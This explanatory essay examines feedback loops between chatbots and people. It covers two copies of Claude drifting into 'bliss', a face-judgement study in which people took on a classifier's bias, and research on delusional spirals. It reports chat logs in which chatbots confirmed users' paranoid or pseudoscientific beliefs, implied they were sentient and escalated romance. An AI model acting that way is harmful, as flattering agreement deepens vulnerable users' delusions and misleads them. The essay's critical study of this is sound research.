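In 2025, Anthropic reported that copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to enter a "spiritual bliss" state when they talked to each other freely. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who ran such conversations recalls that they moved almost immediately to consciousness and philosophy, then to escalating gratitude, and then to something like bliss. According to a figure Ko and Geiping cite, over 90% of the conversations followed this course, ending in symbols and very few words.

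Two copies of a model start in the same place, so they would stay there if each only matched the other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* proposes that a small bias builds up through repetition, comparing this to games of Chinese whispers with AI art, which tend to end in caricature. The two-party formula shows how little bias this would take. Suppose both copies start at 0.1 on a scale of rapture. On each turn, each closes 0.4 of the gap to 1.1 times its partner's position, with the usual pull of 0.1 back toward its start. They settle at 0.17. With a factor of 1.2 they settle at 0.5, and with 1.25 they keep rising and never settle. When only one side amplified, a factor of 1.25 was just enough to bring the user back to where they started.

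Besides amplification, another possible explanation is that two copies with no task each drift toward the same subject because their training favours it, whatever the other says. The end state depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a secondhand summary of later Anthropic tests, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Opus 4, performativity for Opus 4.6, and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5. Haiku's topic fits the habit that Ko and Geiping observed in its debates. Models other than Claude also reach the bliss state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached it in the first half of their dialogues, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5.

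These experiments provide little evidence about how a model and a person influence each other. Two copies of a model share the same biases and reinforce them, while a user will often have different ones. The models in these experiments had only their training and the conversation to draw on, whereas a user can sleep, talk to a friend or notice that the exchange has become absurd. The user can also close the window, while the software kept the models talking for a set number of turns. A person can therefore be drawn back to their starting point by influences that a second model lacks. The comparison may be more apt for users who have few friends to talk to and chat through the night.

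### A biased machine and its users

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the best experimental evidence that people can pick up an exaggerated bias from a machine. The researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

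The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it chose "more sad" every time. If the faces don't help predict the answer, always giving the more common answer is right most often.

Another 50 people judged new sets, saw the classifier's answer after each of their own, and could then change their minds. Before seeing any of its answers, they chose "more sad" 50% of the time. In the last block of trials, 61% of their first answers were "more sad". They gave each first answer before seeing the classifier's, so they weren't simply copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no drift like this. Those who saw the classifier's answers but believed they came from a person drifted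 to 55%, so both the answers and what people believed about their source mattered.

The classifier's answers were fixed during these sessions, so only the people changed, moving toward its 65% without reaching it. The classifier had amplified the bias earlier, when it learned from a different group. Glickman and Sharot therefore showed separately that bias can pass from people to a machine and from a machine to people, but they didn't show two parties changing each other in conversation. The participants don't seem to have brought the bias with them, because the slight bias they showed at first had faded before they met the classifier. The same process can also help, since people who worked with an accurate algorithm in another task became more accurate.

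### Delusional spirals

Folie à deux is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose that chatbots and vulnerable users can reinforce each other's false beliefs. The user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot, which training has made agreeable, confirms it. This strengthens the user's belief because the chatbot seems knowledgeable and impartial. The user then states the belief more firmly, and that stronger version becomes part of the context for the chatbot's next reply.

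*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison. In the classic cases, a person with a psychotic illness passed a delusion to someone close to them who had no such illness, and a chatbot has no illness. Dohnány and colleagues say they use "belief" for a chatbot only as shorthand for the part it plays. Their hypothesis requires only that the chatbot respond as if it shared the suspicion.

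They tested it with 300 simulated conversations of ten turns, in which GPT-4o mini played both sides. The simulated user always began by asking whether colleagues had left them out of lunch on purpose. The system prompts gave the user varying degrees of paranoia and the chatbot one of six manners, from inquisitive to openly paranoid. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message. Each side's paranoia predicted the other's in the next message, with a coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user.

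These coefficients show that both sides move, but they don't establish amplification, because in the two-party formula each party also responds to the other when they are settling on a compromise. The researchers also instructed some chatbots to be paranoid, so they built part of any escalation into the experiment. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that we can learn little about human thinking from simulated users and that many parts of their proposal are speculative.

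*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, most of them found through a support group or press coverage. The median conversation had 14 messages, but some users exchanged tens of thousands over a few months. Where the chatbot was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. About half the users came to believe in pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether AI was sentient.

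The chatbots often went further than the user. When one user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy." Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. Within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too, which could be matching, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient, which adds something new.

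Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same logs to study who influenced whom. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, and 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' did. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will too, and this effect then fades. The table shows the estimated strength and half-life of the effect in each direction. Strength is in log odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Half-life is measured in messages sent by the party being influenced.

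| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life | Average in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot that soon faded, while the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. The chatbot's largest average influence was on itself. When the half-life is long, the effects of successive messages accumulate. If every reply endorsed a delusion, the chatbot's influence on itself would build up to about four times that of a single reply, while its influence on the user would less than double. In the two-party formula, this strong self-influence would mean a weak pull back to the start, which by itself leads to near-surrender rather than escalation. It also suggests a different remedy from reducing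 sycophancy. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion.

The statistical model fitted the logs much better when it included an influence of the chatbot on the user. Mehta and colleagues take this as evidence of a feedback loop, but note that it doesn't prove causation. One reason for doubt is that the labels were imperfect. Human raters disagreed with about a third of the labels that marked user messages as delusional, and the labels missed a fifth of the messages the raters considered delusional. Because a chatbot's reply reflects the message it answers, it gives a second indication of the user's state of mind. The reply could therefore help predict the user's next message without having influenced it. The labels also record only whether a message endorsed a delusion, so they can't show whether a belief grew stronger.

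### Did users bring the belief with them?

People had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots, and radio and television may have supplied the content of those delusions without causing the illness. According to *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), many reported cases of "AI psychosis" involve existing mental health conditions. According to *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, the diagnosis is unknown for most people in such reports. The logs can't show whether chatbots cause the illness or only supply the content of delusions, because they include no comparison group of similar users whose chats went well, and few came with any medical history.

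The two explanations can both be true, because a user who arrives with a false belief can leave with a stronger one. A user whose belief would have grown anyway is a harder case. In the two-party formula, suppose an illness moves the point to which the user returns, from 1 to 1.5, while the chatbot only matches. The user settles at 1.25, as with the amplifying chatbot, but the matching chatbot settles at 1.0, below the user, whereas the amplifying one reached 1.5, above the user.

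By this test, the logs suggest amplification, because the chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as their users did. But a long reply has more room for an endorsement than a short message, and the chatbots may have been elaborating on beliefs that users had already stated and saw no need to repeat. One user's history is stronger evidence. They began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character. They don't seem to have held that belief before the conversation, though they may already have been vulnerable to it.

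Researchers can test the chatbot's side by giving old conversations to new models. *DelusionEval* (2026) did this with 677 histories from 18 users and found that current chatbots still show behaviours linked to delusional spirals. Because the users' messages are fixed, this kind of test can't show whether a different reply would have changed the users' beliefs.

Deliberately encouraging delusions would be unethical, but an experiment could use a milder belief, such as how promising a user thinks their business idea is. Researchers would randomly assign people to a chatbot that matches their enthusiasm, one that goes slightly beyond it, or one that keeps its first assessment. They would record how the user and the chatbot each rate the idea after every exchange, and continue well past the tenth, since the user in the worked example looked calmer until then.
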